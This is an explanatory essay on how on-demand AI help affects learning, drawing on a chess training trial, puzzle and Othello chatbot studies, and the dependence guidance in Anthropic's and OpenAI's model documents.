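In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) compared controlled help with help on demand over 12 weeks. They recruited 216 chess-club members who had trained for at least a year, about half aged 18 or younger. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the members received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

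All the students practised on the same platform against a computer opponent matched to their level. According to its website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the platform alerted students when a position contained an important opportunity but did not reveal the move. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. A randomly chosen group could also press a button to reveal the best move at any time.

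Students with only the controlled help improved by 64%, and those with the button by 30%. The button group had played better during training but did worse in tests without AI. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the difference was still there weeks later, so the disruption of losing the button is unlikely to explain it. Since both groups improved, the button group learned less rather than losing skill they already had.

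Part of the gap may come from less practice. Students with the button played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. The rest of the fall, from 49% to 30%, would have to come from learning less per game.

INSEAD Knowledge reports that the harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea that students learn most from problems they can just about solve. However, the students chose when to ask for help, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap.

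Having the button reduced learning at least as much for stronger players as for weaker ones. The reduction was smaller for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than similar students without the button.

The trial had no group that used the platform without AI tips. Both groups improved more than club members who had not joined the study, but those members also did not play the platform's training games. The trial therefore shows that controlled help was better than help on demand, but does not show whether it was better than practice with no help. In the Turkish maths trial, students with the guided tutor did only about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

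Unlike the Turkish students who had ordinary chatbot help, the chess students knew that they were relying on help too much. Their requests still rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group picked "no tips", the most popular option. Telling people about the risk is therefore unlikely to be enough when they can get the answer with one click.

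Knowledge at Wharton suggests limiting the number of requests or making students wait 30 seconds for a hint. The trial tested neither idea. The experiment by Fischer and colleagues is a reason to test such delays before adopting them.

### The price of help and the way people ask for it

Deducting points for help is a milder restriction than removing the help button. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, a solved puzzle earned 1 point, and each request for help lost one group 0.1 points and another 0.18 points. Participants made an average of 6.7 requests with the smaller deduction and 3.3 with the larger one, though the difference was significant only by a lenient test.

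Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working before they first asked for help. Those who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more. After the researchers controlled for this share and for initial ability, the number of requests had no clear link with improvement. Asking late may therefore do less harm than asking early, but people who keep trying before they ask may also be more determined, which could explain why they improved more.

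People can also ask a chatbot for different kinds of help. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) refers to a long-standing problem in education called the *assistance dilemma*: help supports learners, but withholding some of it can make them learn more. With a general chatbot, how much help to get is largely up to the user.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) examined how people used that freedom in two board games. In the first, Connect Four, 139 people solved a puzzle with a chatbot and then a similar one alone. Those who did better alone had more often explained their thinking to the chatbot. The researchers then tested whether the pattern held in Othello, where players try to finish with the most discs on a 64-square board.

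In Othello, 111 people played one endgame with the chatbot and two without it, while a comparison group of 100 played all three without it. The researchers gave the chatbot the best next move in advance so that differences in its accuracy would not distort the results. They classified each message by its purpose and compared each person's mix of messages with their final disc count.

| Type of message | Correlation with score using AI | Correlation with later score alone |
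|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

"Thinking aloud" includes proposing a move and giving a reason. One player wanted to play a square because it would capture the most discs, and the chatbot pointed out that the move would let the opponent take a corner. The player then discovered that they had misunderstood how diagonals worked. The chatbot could correct the mistake because the player had revealed it. A player who only asked "now?" after each turn narrowly won with the chatbot but did badly without it.

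The chatbot users averaged about 27 discs in the aided game, compared with 22 for the never-assisted group. In the later games, they were only 0.25 discs ahead, which could easily be chance. Even so, they rated their success in the final round higher. Those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished 1.8 discs ahead of the never-assisted group. The study therefore shows no clear harm to most chatbot users, and those who explained their thinking most may have gained.

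But the players chose how to talk, and those who explained their moves may have been paying more attention to the board anyway. Li and colleagues adjusted for players' confidence, self-rated skill and the quality of one unaided move. These measures barely predicted later scores even among players who were never assisted, so the adjustment does not rule out a difference in attention or ability. The later games also came straight after the aided one and were very similar to it.

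Li and colleagues tested whether the wording of players' messages affects the help that AI models give. They reworded the messages, kept the rest of each conversation the same and gave the edited conversations to four models. Direct requests for a move produced more direct answers, and questions about the previous move produced more explanation of the board. Users can therefore change what kind of help they receive. To find out whether this helps them later, researchers would have to assign some people to think aloud.

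People who think aloud to a chatbot can still get a ready-made answer. When players named a move and asked whether it was good, the chatbot often gave them the best move. Someone who wants to practise may do better to ask why a move failed or what could follow from it.

### What AI developers ask of their models

AI developers have started to address dependence in the guidance they write to shape their models' behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to encourage reliance that is against a person's real interest, but considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve their own abilities.

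OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists human agency and faithfulness to human intent among five values OpenAI's models should follow. OpenAI treats people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value, so a model that follows this guidance would normally give an answer to someone who asks for one. That can be difficult when people want conflicting things, as the chess students did when they asked for help during a game that conflicted with what they wanted from their training.

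Guidance does not show how models behave, let alone how the guidance affects users. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports tests of how Claude responds to conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of whether it tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of prompts for testing whether models follow the document's principles. All these tests examine the models' replies.

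Neither company appears to have published data on whether its guidance makes users less dependent or better at working alone. Either company could randomly assign willing users to a model with or without the guidance on dependence, then test both groups without AI some weeks later. A control group that never used AI during the study would show whether users of either version had learned less than they would have without it.

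### The objection to withholding answers

A chatbot that gives an adult a hint instead of an answer may be treating them like a pupil. The person may have a deadline, or know that they will never need to do the task alone. The chatbot usually cannot tell, and the person loses out if it guesses wrong. In the Othello study, one player scored only 19 discs with the chatbot, then averaged 36 without it, which tied for the best result. The player still described the chatbot's guidance as "not helpful", because they wanted to know which move was best.

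Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. In the trial by Fischer and colleagues, students who knew less at the start benefited most from the tutor, so limiting access could deprive them of useful explanations. The benefits were also larger for students less inclined to procrastinate, so a single rule would be too strict for some students and too lax for others.

The objection is weaker when other people bear the risk. Passengers have an interest in whether a pilot can fly by hand, and patients have an interest in whether a nurse can notice a wrong drug without a scanner. An employer who requires such staff to practise without the aid protects the public, even if the staff would rather use it.

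When people mainly risk their own learning, letting them choose the restriction avoids much of the problem. The chess students who would have preferred no tips might have accepted a session in which they could not press the button. The timing of the choice probably matters, because people who can lift the restriction during a difficult game face the same temptation as before. Researchers could test this by letting students choose their level of help before each session and allowing only some of them to change it during the session.
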